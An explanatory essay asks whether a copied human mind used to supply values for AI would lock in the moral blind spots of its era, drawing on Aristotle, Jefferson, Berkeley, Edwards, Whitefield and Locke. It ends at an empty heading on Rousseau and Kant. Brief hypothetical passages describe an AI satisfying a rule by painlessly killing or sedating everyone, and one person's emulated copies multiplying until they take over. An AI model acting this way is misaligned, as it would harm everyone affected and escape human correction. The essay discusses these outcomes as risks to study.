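# Would a copied human mind lock in the moral blind spots of its era?

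## Copying one person's mind as a source of values for AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a mind with a computer program that reproduces one person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has done this with a human brain. Neuroscientists and doctors want the technology mostly for experiments that they cannot perform on living people. Researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) also discuss it, because somebody has to supply the values that a powerful AI will act on, and a copied person would already have a full set.

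In this section, the *template* is the person whose brain is copied, and the *copy* is the resulting emulated mind. One worry is that the copy's values would depend on who the template was and when they lived. Thoughtful people of earlier centuries defended slavery, thought that women should obey men and saw little wrong in cruelty to animals. Many of them were trying hard to be good. If people alive today are wrong about something equally serious, a copy of one of them will probably be wrong about it too, and might hold great power for a very long time.

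### Why copy values instead of writing them down

*Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. The direct approach is to write down what people want as rules a machine can follow, but this goes wrong quickly. A machine with a rule to prevent suffering could follow it by killing everyone painlessly. If killing were also banned, the machine could sedate everyone permanently. Banning sedation would still leave other loopholes, because each new rule covers only the failures that somebody thought of. Most people can see at once that these outcomes are terrible, but they could not write a complete list of rules that excludes every such outcome.

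Mistakes of this kind matter more as the machine gets more capable. Anna Salamon explained why in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work.) She argued that anything intelligent with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and that more intelligence allows deeper changes, as shown by the progress from our ancestors' chipped stones to our laptops. Most changes on a very large scale would kill us. Values already differ starkly between animal species, and designed minds could have a much wider range. Salamon described the designer's task as "threading a needle", because only a small region of that range would let human beings and their arrangements survive.

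Copying a person's brain would avoid the need to specify values for an AI. The idea rests on a hypothesis in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report suggested that to emulate a brain, engineers need a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They do not need to understand how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness. If that is right, the same should hold for values. Whatever makes the person keep promises or wince at an injured dog is somewhere in the brain's structure, so engineers who copy the whole structure would copy it too, without having to identify it.

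Engineers who copy a person's mind without being able to tell which parts of it produce kindness will also be unable to tell which parts produce prejudice, so they will have no way to leave the prejudice out.

Training an AI on a person's writing would be easier than copying their brain, but it would reproduce less of their mind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to distinguish *simulation* from *emulation*. The model is a simulation because it reproduces the person's style and stated opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different minds could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that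 there wasn't one, because it works by the same internal causes as the original brain. Besides the moral convictions the person wrote down, an emulation would carry the assumptions they never thought to mention, which are where one would look for the errors of their era.

### Scan, model, run

The procedure has three steps. The first is to *scan* the brain finely enough to see individual synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell acts on another. Present methods destroy the brain. Technicians fix it chemically after death, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces the cells from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of one human brain would take up at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes).

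The second step is to *model* what the scan shows. A wiring map gives the connections but not how strongly each one acts, how readily each cell fires or how either changes with experience. Someone has to work these out and put them into equations. The third step is to *run* the equations on a computer connected to a simulated or robotic body, so that the copy can see and act.

As of late 2026, none of the steps is close to complete for a human being. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the original release contained only 104 fully checked cells out of some 16,000. Complete maps exist for a few small animals. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a press release of September 2026, describes one with 166,700 neurons. A human brain has about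 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. Modelling lags behind mapping. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, write that neuroscientists can image neural tissue in extreme detail but cannot yet turn the images into models that reliably reproduce the activity they measure, partly because synapses that look alike can behave differently. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates three to eight years for emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish, and "likely a few decades" for a human.

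Some projects with similar names have a different aim. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported on a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model may well be useful to neuroscience, but it would not be a copy of any one person's mind.

Advanced AI could speed up whole brain emulation, though perhaps not enough for emulation to come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum memo, suggests that a superintelligent AI might solve the intellectual problems, but that physical work such as soaking and slicing tissue or growing neurons in a dish would still take time. Even with such help, the memo estimates six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more probably over a year. If so, the first very powerful AI would not be a copied person. People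 could still appoint a copy later to govern, to design other AI systems, or to serve as the standard of human values for checking them. The worry about inherited moral errors applies to all of these roles, because in each the copy's moral judgments would decide something for everyone else.

### The case for trusting a copy

Salamon and Shulman's main argument for emulations is that they are a "relatively known quantity" compared with AI built from scratch, because people have thousands of years' experience of what motivates other people and how they go wrong. Salamon said that emulations "have our values" and would care whether the rest of us come to harm, though she added "maybe" and, showing a picture of soldiers marching, said that this has downsides too. Their argument therefore assumes only that human values are familiar and leave room for human beings, not that they are good.

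Salamon and Shulman also did not expect a world of emulations to stay as it was. They treated emulation as a platform for building safe AGI. If one country reached emulation four years before its nearest rival, the same lead the United States had with the nuclear bomb, and ran its copied researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand years of working time to design safety measures. Salamon thought the odds of a good outcome were "probably better" with emulation than without. She was least sure whether anyone could make emulation arrive first, because the same brain research also helps people build brain-like AI. This plan matters for the question of blind spots because the copies would design the AGI, and a moral error they share could pass into a system that is not itself an emulation.

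*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay posted to an AI safety forum in 2025, argues that a less intelligent agent could reliably have a much more intelligent one on its side, which people in the field sometimes doubt. Its "existence proof" is an emulation made by scanning a person's brain and run faster than the original. The emulation would outthink that person but remember the same childhood, love the same family and want the same things done. The essay's weak thesis is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, enough to protect her and to object to anyone taking her apart for raw materials. Its strong thesis is that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible, which the essay considers approximately true of some people and not of others. It allows for exceptions, such as an emulation that is tortured or one that runs ten thousand times faster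 than everything around it until it goes mad.

If the proof works, it establishes alignment with only one person. The essay acknowledges this, rejecting the idea of "human values" and defending only the alignment of a single agent to a single principal. But the more closely the AI is aligned with that person, the more exactly it preserves whatever that person gets wrong, so a near-perfect copy of a conscientious slaveholder would be a success by the essay's measure.

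The essay also concedes that an emulation left to itself would tend to drift from its original's state of mind, so it would have to keep studying the original to keep matching it. The essay treats this drift as a defect to guard against. For someone worried about moral error, drift is less clearly a defect, because a copy that always matches its original can't improve on it.

### The objection in five premises

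The worry about copying the errors of an era combines several claims, and they need different kinds of evidence. Set out in order, they are these:

1. Serious, well-meaning people of the past had moral blind spots, that is, grave moral errors that they did not recognise as errors.
2. People alive now probably have some too.
3. A faithful copy of a person alive now inherits that person's blind spots.
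4. A copy that lasts and holds power weakens the processes that have corrected such errors in the past.
5. The copy's own capacity to revise its views does not make up for that loss.

If all five hold, copying a mind risks *value lock-in*, a point after which the values of the powerful can change far less than before.

Someone could accept premises 1 to 3 and still see no special reason to avoid copying. Together they imply that a copy would be about as mistaken as its template. But every living judge and head of government is about as mistaken too, as would be any list of values a committee wrote this year, and no one from a wiser century is available to copy instead. A copy would be worse than an ordinary person in power only if, as premise 4 claims, it gets in the way of correction.

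Salamon's own list of what digital minds can do gives that claim some support. They are potentially immortal and can run faster than anyone who might argue with them. She also warned that one person's copies could multiply until a single clan of them took over. An operator who disliked how a copy was changing could restart it from an earlier snapshot. Living people with bad ideas, by contrast, grow old, lose office and die. The objection holds only if a good deal of moral progress has depended on this, which is a historical question.

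Premise 3 looks almost true by definition, since an emulation that dropped the template's convictions would be a poor emulation. But there is some room for doubt, because a society's error may persist partly through law, money and neighbours' expectations, which a scan does not capture.

Defenders of copying can accept the objection's claims about history and inheritance and dispute mainly premise 5. A human mind can revise its values. A code of conduct written in 1800 still has the same words, whereas a person of 1800 who had somehow stayed alive would have had two centuries to meet freed slaves, lose arguments and feel ashamed. A faithful copy would inherit the template's ability to learn and feel remorse along with the template's mistakes. This is a real advantage over written rules, and the objection fails if the advantage is large enough. Its size depends on how far people really do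 revise their moral views, and on whether anyone lets the copy revise its own.

The reply to premise 5 also depends on engineering. Learning changes the brain physically over hours, days and weeks, and these slow changes are the part that scientists are furthest from reproducing. In the web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues list the minimum requirements for an emulation as nearly all of the neurons, accurate wiring, a diversity of cell types and the right timing, but not the ability to learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes most existing attempts as frozen, meaning that the strengths of their connections never change. A frozen human emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a new memory, and nobody could persuade it of anything for longer than that. The reply therefore needs a copy that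 is faithful in how it learns as well as in what it believes on the day of the scan. If the engineers got the learning rules slightly wrong, the result, according to the memo, would probably be something like the effect of long-term drug use, with a recognisable person whose learning, emotional control and personality have shifted. Such a copy could still change its mind, though not necessarily in the direction that the template would have taken.

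## What a moral blind spot is

A *moral blind spot* is a grave moral error that someone fails to recognise while sincerely trying to act well. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) applied the phrase to crusaders, inquisitors, colonisers and slave-owners. Many of them were proud of what they did, and Williams suspected that many genuinely believed in it, but admitted this was an impression and not a historian's finding.

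An error that harms people counts as grave here only if the harm is closer to death or slavery than to insult or inconvenience, a threshold taken from Evan Williams. His article is about *moral catastrophe*, which is wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and shared by much of a society. American slavery qualifies partly because people who owned no slaves still bought what slaves produced. A blind spot, by contrast, can belong to a single person. In an ordinary life it may ruin only a household, because one person's reach is limited. A copy with enough power could do harm on the scale of a catastrophe even if nobody else shared its error.

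### Three things that resemble a blind spot

People who know that something is wrong and do it anyway have a different failing. A forum essay, *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, suggests that this failing explains more of history than we like to think. The essay calls it "comfortable" to believe that past generations did terrible things because of false moral views, since we can then tell ourselves we have learned better. It raises the worry that humanity "just regularly and knowingly does the wrong thing". The difference matters when deciding whether to copy a mind. A copy of a knowing wrongdoer might govern badly, but it could still give sound answers if its only job were to tell other people what is right. A copy with a blind spot would give the wrong answer and believe it was right.

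Open moral disagreement also differs from a moral blind spot. People disagree about abortion, and if the question has a right answer, at least one side is making a serious mistake. But the disagreement alone doesn't show which side is mistaken, and calling one side's view a blind spot means taking the other side. Some people also keep their blind spots after hearing a question argued in public. *Ethics of Ignorance* (2020), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes people who have never considered a moral question from people who have considered it and are mistaken, and either kind can have a blind spot. Whoever chooses the template could ask the candidates about abortion before the scan, but couldn't ask them about a wrong that nobody has thought of yet.

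Factual ignorance is the easiest of the three to correct. Wieland (2016), in *Willful Ignorance*, imagines a slaveholder who has inherited a plantation abroad without knowing that its workers are unpaid and cannot leave. If her values are sound, one letter describing their conditions will horrify her. She has no moral blind spot, unlike Wieland's second slaveholder, who knows that she keeps slaves, that they suffer and that they are persons like herself, but still does not see that keeping them is wrong.

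Much of the philosophical writing about past ignorance is about blame. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, treats the difference between calling an act wrong and blaming the person who did it as the crucial distinction in the area. Blame matters little here, because a powerful copy's error does as much damage whether or not the copy is to blame for it. But to decide whether to blame an ancient slaveholder, philosophers have to ask whether she could have known better, and that question does matter here, because a faithful copy would inherit whatever ability to know better the original person had.

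### Where blind spots come from

Some blind spots rest on false factual beliefs. Evan Williams compares two anti-Semites who both favour genocide. One thinks it is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and the other thinks all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. Williams considers neither much guiltier than the other, since both take part in the same project. But they would need different correction. Proof that there is no conspiracy would remove the second man's reason, while the first could accept every fact about Jewish people and still favour genocide.

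Facts can correct a belief of this kind only if they reach the person who holds it, and the practice often prevents that. In *Culture and Responsibility*, Benson (2001) points out that oppression sustains itself partly by hiding the evidence that its victims deserve better. A master who never works beside his slaves and has taught them to keep quiet will see little sign of what they can do.

Other blind spots are mistakes about whose interests or rights deserve moral weight. In an August 1814 letter to Edward Coles, a younger Virginian slaveholder, Thomas Jefferson wrote that few of the planters who were in their prime when he entered politics had doubted that the people they held were "as legitimate subjects of property as their horses or cattle". When the quarrel with Britain made these planters fear for their own liberty, "it was not easy to carry them the whole length of the principles"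 they were invoking. They already believed in liberty but thought too few people were entitled to it.

Correcting an error of that sort takes an argument that starts from a principle the person accepts and shows that it covers someone they have left out. In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) holds that all progress in moral belief works in roughly this way. She argues that people deepen their grasp of moral concepts they already have, because they could not absorb or spread totally new ones. If she is right, ignorance of new moral ideas cannot explain the failures of past societies, and a copied mind would already have the concepts it needed when it was scanned, though it might still refuse to apply them.

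People can also go wrong because they cannot imagine living any other way. Bernard Williams gave this explanation of Greek slavery in *Shame and Necessity*. The Greeks knew that slavery was dreadful. Athenian courts accepted a slave's evidence only under torture. Free people could be enslaved if they were captured in war, and everybody counted this among the worst things that could happen to anyone. According to some surviving verses, a slave has the same flesh as other people and only chance has enslaved his body. But most Greeks could not imagine their world without slavery. On Bernard Williams's account, they thought it was necessary rather than just, so they hardly raised the question of its justice.

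Argument can do little in such a case, because a Greek could agree with every premise and still ask who would do the work. He would have needed to see a working alternative, such as a city that fed itself and mined its silver without slaves. Aristotle came close to this thought in *Politics*, where he wrote that masters would not want slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, but he treated the idea as a fantasy from the poets. Bernard Williams thought that modern people are in a similar position. We know of brutal and arbitrary ways in which society treats people, he argued, but hesitate to call them unjust, partly because we have watched supposed alternatives collapse. A copy would therefore need more than private thought to correct this kind of blind spot. Somebody would have to be free to build the alternative where the copy could see it.

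### Ignorance that suits its holder

Moody-Adams thinks that the main obstacle to moral progress lies elsewhere, in what she calls *affected ignorance*: "choosing not to know what one can and should know". Often this is just refusing to consider whether a practice one takes part in might be wrong. Wieland, who calls it wilful ignorance, turns her remarks into a set of conditions. Someone is wilfully ignorant of a fact if

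1. the fact implies that something they do, or something another person does, is wrong;
2. they should have considered it;
3. they could have considered it;
4. they do not consider it;
5. the reason is that considering it would be inconvenient.

The truth can be inconvenient for different reasons. Moody-Adams describes a torturer who calls one of his methods "the parrot's swing", a banker who insists on not knowing how the bank makes its profits, a mother who never asks how her son can afford such expensive presents, and a university administrator who will not look into a complaint of harassment. In Wieland's reading, the torturer and the banker want to carry on as they are, the administrator is protecting her own image or the school's because she failed to prevent the harassment, and the mother is acting out of love for her son.

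Affected ignorance is chosen, but it can still be real ignorance because, as Wieland notes, the person may well not know that she is choosing it. This is also why it can count as a blind spot. A slaveholder who avoids the subject without noticing can sincerely believe she is decent. Once she notices and carries on, she becomes a knowing wrongdoer. There is no sharp line between these two conditions, and a person could move back and forth between them in an afternoon.

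Losing her motive would correct her. Copying might even help with this, because a copy needs no servants and owns no plantation, so it has less reason to protect the practices that made its template comfortable. But it would remember the template's life as its own, and it would have to think badly of that life to admit the wrong. It would also still love the people the template loved, some of whom did the same things. And if the copy governed, it would gain a new motive for not looking closely at the harm its decisions caused.

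Philosophers dispute how much past moral error was affected ignorance. Moody-Adams argues that no culture can make its members unable to see that a practice is wrong, because anyone who has learned to negate a statement can question how society works. Neil Levy, whom Wieland quotes, replies that Greeks could no doubt form the sentence "A world without slavery is possible", but that being able to imagine something is very far from having a reason to take it seriously.

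Benson considers the harder case of a male Greek slave who accepts slavery as necessary and more or less legitimate. He has some incentives not to question it, and little to gain in practice from doing so. But his upbringing has taught him to think of himself as another person's equipment, and almost everyone around him sees slavery as a fixed condition of life. He would have to see it as something people had made and could discuss before he could look for reasons against it. It is hard to believe that he avoids the question because the truth would be inconvenient. Moody-Adams's explanation fits many masters, but it cannot fully explain an error that some slaves shared.

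People can be to blame for their ignorance without having deliberately chosen to look away. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017) argues that ancient slaveholders, the sexists of the 1950s and present-day meat eaters can be culpable for ignorance that everyone around them shares, because it often comes from vice. If so, changing the copy's circumstances would not be enough to remove the blind spot, since a faithful copy would inherit the vice as well.

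### Aristotle, who examined slavery and defended it

Aristotle knew that slavery had critics. Near the start of *Politics*, written around 350 BCE, he reports that some people think a master's rule over slaves is contrary to nature, and that it is unjust because only law makes one man a slave and another free. A few pages later he asks whether all slavery violates nature. He answers that it does not, and says the question presents "no difficulty".

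Aristotle starts from the claim that everything made of parts has a ruling part and a subject part. The soul rules the body, and human beings rule tame animals, which are better off for it. He then claims that some people differ from others as the body differs from the soul. They can follow another person's reasoning but can't reason for themselves. He concludes that such people are slaves by nature and that having a master is good for them.

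Aristotle then concedes that his critics are partly right, because many people are slaves only by the custom that the victors in a war own those they capture, and the war may have been unjust. He says that nature aims to give slaves and free men different bodies but often fails, and that the beauty of a soul is hard to see. He also says that master and slave have no common interest where slavery rests only on law and force. These concessions would condemn a large part of Greek slavery as it existed and leave a buyer at the slave market with no reliable way to tell a natural slave from an unlucky prisoner, but Aristotle did not draw that conclusion.

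Aristotle's view of slavery meets the definition of a blind spot, and it had more than one cause. He was wrong about what enslaved people could do, and Benson suggests that an aristocrat's life may have hidden the evidence from him. He also thought that a household could not manage without slaves. Convenience explains less, because as a privileged free man he had every reason to avoid the subject, yet he examined it. Benson concludes that Aristotle is at least as likely to have been unable to see the wrong as to have been protecting his privileges, though this inability is far from established.

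Aristotle knew the argument that slavery was unjust, and he had an answer to it. Bernard Williams thought this answer left Aristotle worse off than people who had never theorised about slavery. Most Greeks at least saw that slavery rested on force, but to call it just, Aristotle had to deny that a properly allocated slave was, in the deepest sense, coerced. A copy with his habits of mind might also respond to criticism by building a better defence.

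Aristotle spent several chapters on slavery because some of his contemporaries disputed it. Hardly anyone but Plato disputed the subordination of women, and Aristotle's key argument for it is little more than a phrase, that a woman has the capacity to deliberate but in her "it lacks authority". An examiner who looked for a template's errors among the positions the template defended at length would therefore find Aristotle's error about slavery but might well miss his error about women.

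### Jefferson, who condemned slavery and kept slaves

Jefferson's case is almost the reverse. In *Query XVIII*, a chapter of his *Notes on the State of Virginia*, he called the relation of master to slave "the most unremitting despotism" and wrote, "I tremble for my country when I reflect that God is just". According to *Thomas Jefferson's Attitudes Toward Slavery*, published by Monticello, the museum at his plantation, he opposed slavery publicly all his life and drafted laws against its spread. But by Monticello's count, he owned 607 people over his lifetime and sold or gave away more than a hundred. He legally freed seven, five of them in his will, according to Monticello's *Jefferson and Slavery*.

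The letter to Coles shows how he managed it. Coles meant to free the people he held and wanted Jefferson to lead a campaign for emancipation. Jefferson answered that justice and love of country both pleaded for the slaves, and that it was "a mortal reproach to us" that they had pleaded so long in vain. But he said he was too old for the work and could offer only his prayers. He advised Coles to stay in Virginia, keep the people he had, feed and clothe them well, and argue gently for change. Coles rejected the excuse in his reply of September 1814, pointing out that Benjamin Franklin had done equally arduous work when he was older than Jefferson. He wrote that "the weighty influence of habit and interest" stood in the way of a "mere passive principle of right". Coles planned to move north-west of the Ohio River and take his former slaves with him.

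Jefferson recognised that slavery was wrong, so his failing was mostly not a blind spot, and he is poor evidence for the premise that serious, well-meaning people had them. But his beliefs about black people were a blind spot. In *Notes on the State of Virginia, Query 14*, he advanced it "as a suspicion only" that they were inferior to whites. By 1814 he was basing advice on that suspicion. He told Coles that people raised in slavery were "as incapable as children of taking care of themselves" and that their mixing with whites produced "a degradation". His plan was to free those born after a certain date, educate them and send them out of the country. His beliefs about black people made immediate emancipation look irresponsible, which gave him a reason to wait.

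Jefferson did say that evidence of black people's talents might change his mind. In a letter quoted by Poplar Forest, the museum at his other Virginia estate, he told a correspondent that nobody wished more than he did to see "such proofs as you exhibit" of those talents. Yet he lived for decades among hundreds of black people whose skills he relied on, and this never seems to have been enough to convince him.

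If someone had copied Jefferson's mind, the copy would have called slavery wrong whenever anyone asked. Without a planter's need for labour, it might even have acted on that judgment, but it would probably also have deported the people it freed.

### What makes a past view an error

All this assumes that Aristotle was wrong about slavery, not merely different from us. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) argues that people who already make moral judgments with some confidence can identify moral progress if they have plausible criteria for it and good evidence that some developments meet them. The spread of human rights is one of its examples. That is enough to call the end of slavery an improvement. But philosophers disagree about what an unrecognised moral error would be, and the worry about copying a mind depends on the answer.

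A moral *realist* thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. On this view, Aristotle's claim was false in the same way that a claim about the planets can be false. Evan Williams, writing for realists, asks them to suppose that some Nazis sincerely believed they were improving the human condition. Their sincerity might reduce the punishment they deserved, he argues, but their lives were still, "morally speaking, spectacularly unsuccessful". Some realists disagree, and hold that people never deserve moral condemnation for missing an obligation that they could not have discovered from the information available to them. Even these realists can regret the harm. Realism leaves the worry about copying fully intact, because the copy, its makers and everyone who might check it could all be making the same moral mistake.

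For a *relativist*, moral claims are true or false only by the standards of some society or person. Evan Williams observes that a relativist would deny that people who live up to their own and their society's views can be committing a great wrong without knowing it. A relativist can still criticize people for holding false beliefs about the facts, or for falling short of their own principles, as the Virginian planters did. Bernard Williams, himself a relativist of sorts about distant ways of life, made one exception, for judgments about past conceptions of social justice, according to *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*. He thought the Greeks themselves already had what they needed to make a charge of injustice.

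Relativism also allows a different objection to a lasting copy. Suppose a person copied in 2026 is still in charge in 2226, when nearly everyone alive has different standards. A relativist could object that the copy rules people by the standards of another era, though not that it has been wrong since the day of the scan. It may be doing something monstrous by the standards of the people it rules, and they may have no way to remove it.

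On a third account, a person's moral outlook is mistaken where they would reject it after reflecting with full information, a vivid sense of other people's lives and consistent principles. A false belief about slaves' abilities, a failure to imagine other social arrangements and a habit of looking away would all normally count as errors, because good reflection would remove them. Defenders of copying have reason to like this account, because the copy would be judged by what it would itself accept on reflection. The remaining danger would be that nobody gives it the time, information or freedom to reflect.

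Mistakes about who counts morally are harder to classify. If Aristotle would have given up his belief in natural slavery after meeting enough former slaves and hearing enough good arguments, he was wrong by his own standards. But a slaveholder might know every fact, hold consistent principles, reflect on them fully, and still exclude some people from moral concern. On this account, neither he nor a copy of his mind would be mistaken. Moral realists regard this as a good reason to reject the account.

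## What serious moral thinkers of the past endorsed

Aristotle and Jefferson are only two cases, and Jefferson is a doubtful one. A fairer way to test the claim that serious, well-meaning people had moral blind spots is to look at people their contemporaries trusted on moral questions, such as clergymen and writers on ethics. A committee choosing a mind to copy would probably look for similar qualifications.

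### Berkeley and Edwards in Newport

Records from Newport, Rhode Island, show that two admired Protestant thinkers took part in slavery in June 1731. George Berkeley, an Anglican clergyman and one of the best-known philosophers of the century, baptised three of the people he owned. Jonathan Edwards, a Massachusetts minister who later became president of Princeton, travelled there and bought an enslaved girl. From Wicked to Wedded's *Venus Bill of Sale* (2021) reproduces part of the receipt, which lists her name as Venus, the date as 7 June and the price as eighty pounds. Edwards later cut the receipt into strips and wrote sermon notes on the back, which is probably why it survives.

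Berkeley had gone to America to set up a college in Bermuda for training missionaries. Hussain, O'Neill and Walsh (2023), in *Working Paper on Berkeley's Legacies at Trinity*, cite deeds from October 1730 in which he bought a man of about twenty and a boy of about fourteen for a total of £156. Trinity College Dublin's *Denaming the Berkeley Library* names four people he enslaved: Philip, Anthony, Edward and Agnes.

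He had published his justification five years before the purchase. Many planters refused to let missionaries baptise their slaves, because they feared that a baptised slave might have a claim to freedom. In a pamphlet of 1725 Berkeley assured them that the liberty promised in the gospel was compatible with "temporal servitude", and that slaves "would only become better slaves by being Christian". He later hinted that he had helped to obtain a legal opinion to the same effect, according to Moriarty, in *A Library by Any Other Name?*

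In *The Querist*, his book on the Irish economy, Berkeley asked whether the state should seize able-bodied beggars and make them slaves to the public for a term of years. Yet he was not generally callous. As a bishop in Ireland, he gave a good deal to charity during the famine of 1740–41, and in his will he limited his funeral to twenty pounds and left the same amount to the poor.

When Trinity College Dublin asked in 2022 whether to keep Berkeley's name on its library, historians disagreed about whether he could have known that slavery was wrong. Nicholas Canny, as Hussain and colleagues report, argued that most educated people in the West hardly questioned slavery then, and that by their standards an owner who treated his slaves fairly did nothing reprehensible. Phil Mullen replied that Berkeley knew the work of Francis Hutcheson, an Irish philosopher who held that all men had a right to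 liberty, because Berkeley had criticised it in print. She added that enslaved people had shown their opposition by rebelling and running away. If Canny is right, almost any educated person copied in 1730 would have accepted slavery. On Mullen's account, there were better people to copy, but a copy of Berkeley would have begun with his rejection of a better view.

Edwards's views on slavery are harder to interpret. *Jonathan Edwards and Slavery* (2025), a conference paper, identifies a draft letter as the only direct textual evidence of them. He wrote it around 1741 to defend another New England minister, whose parishioners had attacked him for keeping slaves. The draft, which Princeton published as *Jonathan Edwards Sr. Letter on Slavery*, consists of rough notes, but readers can follow most of the reasoning.

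Edwards argued that critics of slaveholding lived off the products of slave labour, so they took part in slavery too, only "a step farther off". He told them to defend what they were doing, admit that there was no harm in it, or stop. He also noted that in Scripture God had allowed the Israelites to buy slaves from neighbouring peoples, and he thought it insulted God's goodness to suppose that God would make a standing rule of something unreasonable in itself. He added that the New Testament did not forbid slavery, though it expressly condemned every other sin that was equally common. But he had some doubts about the slave trade. He questioned whether other nations had any business to "disfranchise all the nations of Africa", and seems to have thought it wrong to enslave free Africans but acceptable to own people who were already slaves.

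The same Edwards defined true virtue, in a book published after his death, as benevolence towards being in general. His point about complicity was good, but it counts as much against keeping slaves as against buying sugar. By his own report, the parishioners thought slaveholding was no more defensible than highway robbery. They were right, and the most gifted theologian in the colonies was using his gifts to answer them. Fifty years later his son, also named Jonathan, preached *The injustice and impolicy of the slave trade*, a sermon that also condemned slavery itself.

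### Whitefield and the orphans

George Whitefield, an English evangelist who drew enormous crowds on both sides of the Atlantic, saw plantation slavery firsthand when he travelled overland from Pennsylvania to Georgia. In 1740, after the journey, he published *A Letter to the Inhabitants of Maryland, Virginia, North and South Carolina*, which condemned slaveholders for their cruelty and warned that God would punish it. He declined to say whether Christians could lawfully buy slaves.

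That same year Whitefield founded an orphanage, Bethesda, in Georgia, where the colony's trustees had banned slavery. Free labourers cost more than he could afford. By 1747 he was complaining that it was "impossible for the inhabitants to subsist without the use of slaves", as quoted in the Penn & Slavery Project's *George Whitefield* (2025). He calculated that with slave labour he could have supported a great many orphans for less than half the money, according to the University of Gloucestershire's *Remembering George Whitefield*. His friends bought him a plantation in South Carolina, where slavery was legal. Christianity Today's *Slaveholding Evangelist* (1993) quotes a letter in which he wrote, "One Negro has been given me. Some more I purpose to purchase this week."

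Whitefield also lobbied the trustees to lift the ban, and they did so in 1751, according to The Gospel Coalition's *George Whitefield Founds an Orphanage*. In a letter that year he still disapproved of the slave trade. But he reasoned that it would go on whether he liked it or not, so he would be glad to buy a good number of slaves, make their lives comfortable and bring up their children as Christians. In 1740 he had left open whether keeping slaves was lawful, but he now had no doubt that it was, since Abraham had bought some.

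Whitefield wanted the money to feed orphans and does not seem to have wanted it for himself. He also saw slavery as ordained by Providence for economic stability, according to Dartmouth Library's *George Whitefield Early Supporter*, and as early as 1740 he was planning to buy black children for a school near Philadelphia. His ignorance looks at least partly affected, because he became certain about slavery at about the time certainty was useful to him. A copied mind that was running something as worthwhile as an orphanage, and was short of money, might also become certain of whatever view helped it raise funds.

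### What did Locke believe?

People most often cite John Locke, the English philosopher of natural rights and government by consent, as an example of a serious moral thinker who endorsed slavery, but he is weaker evidence than he seems. In 1669, as a secretary, he worked on a constitution for the colony of Carolina that gave every freeman "absolute power and authority over his negro slaves". In 1672 he acquired shares in the Royal African Company, which shipped enslaved Africans to the colonies.

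In the *Second Treatise* of 1689, Locke allowed slavery in only one situation. Someone who starts an unjust war forfeits his life, so his captor may put him to work instead of killing him. The captor gains no right over the man's children. Carolina's slavery passed from mother to child, and no one born into it had started a war, so the practice appears unjust under his theory. Scholars disagree about whether Locke saw this. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2024) summarises two readings. Robert Bernasconi and Anika Maaza Mann think he meant the chapter to justify the enslavement of Africans, while William Uzgalis thinks it argues against American slavery and against Locke's own behaviour. Hinshelwood (2013), in *The Carolinian Context of John Locke’s Theory of Slavery*, complains that this debate overlooks Carolina's trade in enslaved Indians, in which Locke was also deeply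 involved.

Scholars disagree about what the manuscripts show. In 2004 the historian David Armitage argued that Locke strengthened the clause on masters' power with words in his own hand, and left the clause alone when he revised the document in 1682, while he was beginning the *Two Treatises*. The philosopher Charles Mills concluded that racism was the best explanation. After returning to the archives, Holly Brewer reported in *Whose Fundamental Constitutions?* (2024) that the manuscripts do not support Armitage's main claims. She had argued earlier, in *Slavery, Sovereignty, and “Inheritable Blood”* (2017), that Locke came to oppose slavery as he turned against the Stuart kings. As a colonial official in the 1690s, Locke worked to end the royal policy of giving land to anyone who imported slaves, and he wrote "Well done" when the governor of Virginia acted against it in 1699.

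Even Locke's shares are ambiguous evidence of his views on slavery. *John Locke's Royal African Company and Bahamas Adventurer Slave Stock* (2025) presents evidence that other people transferred them to him, probably as pay, and that he sold them all just before the company became profitable. He may have sold them because he needed the cash, had quarrelled with the king, or had misgivings about slavery.

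Locke may have believed in equality but failed to see that it covered Africans, which would be a blind spot. He may have known better and gone along with slavery anyway. Or he may have changed his mind in middle age, in which case a copy made in 1672 would have differed from one made in 1699. Later readers disagreed about his views. In *John Locke, Abolitionism, and the Reactionary Enlightenment*, Smith (2025) recounts that eighteenth-century campaigners on both sides of the slavery debate claimed Locke as an ally, though by the 1850s slavery's leading American defenders were calling him a charlatan. If people who have read Locke's account books cannot tell what he thought, a committee that has read a candidate's published essays should not be too sure what that candidate believes.

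### Rousseau and Kant on women

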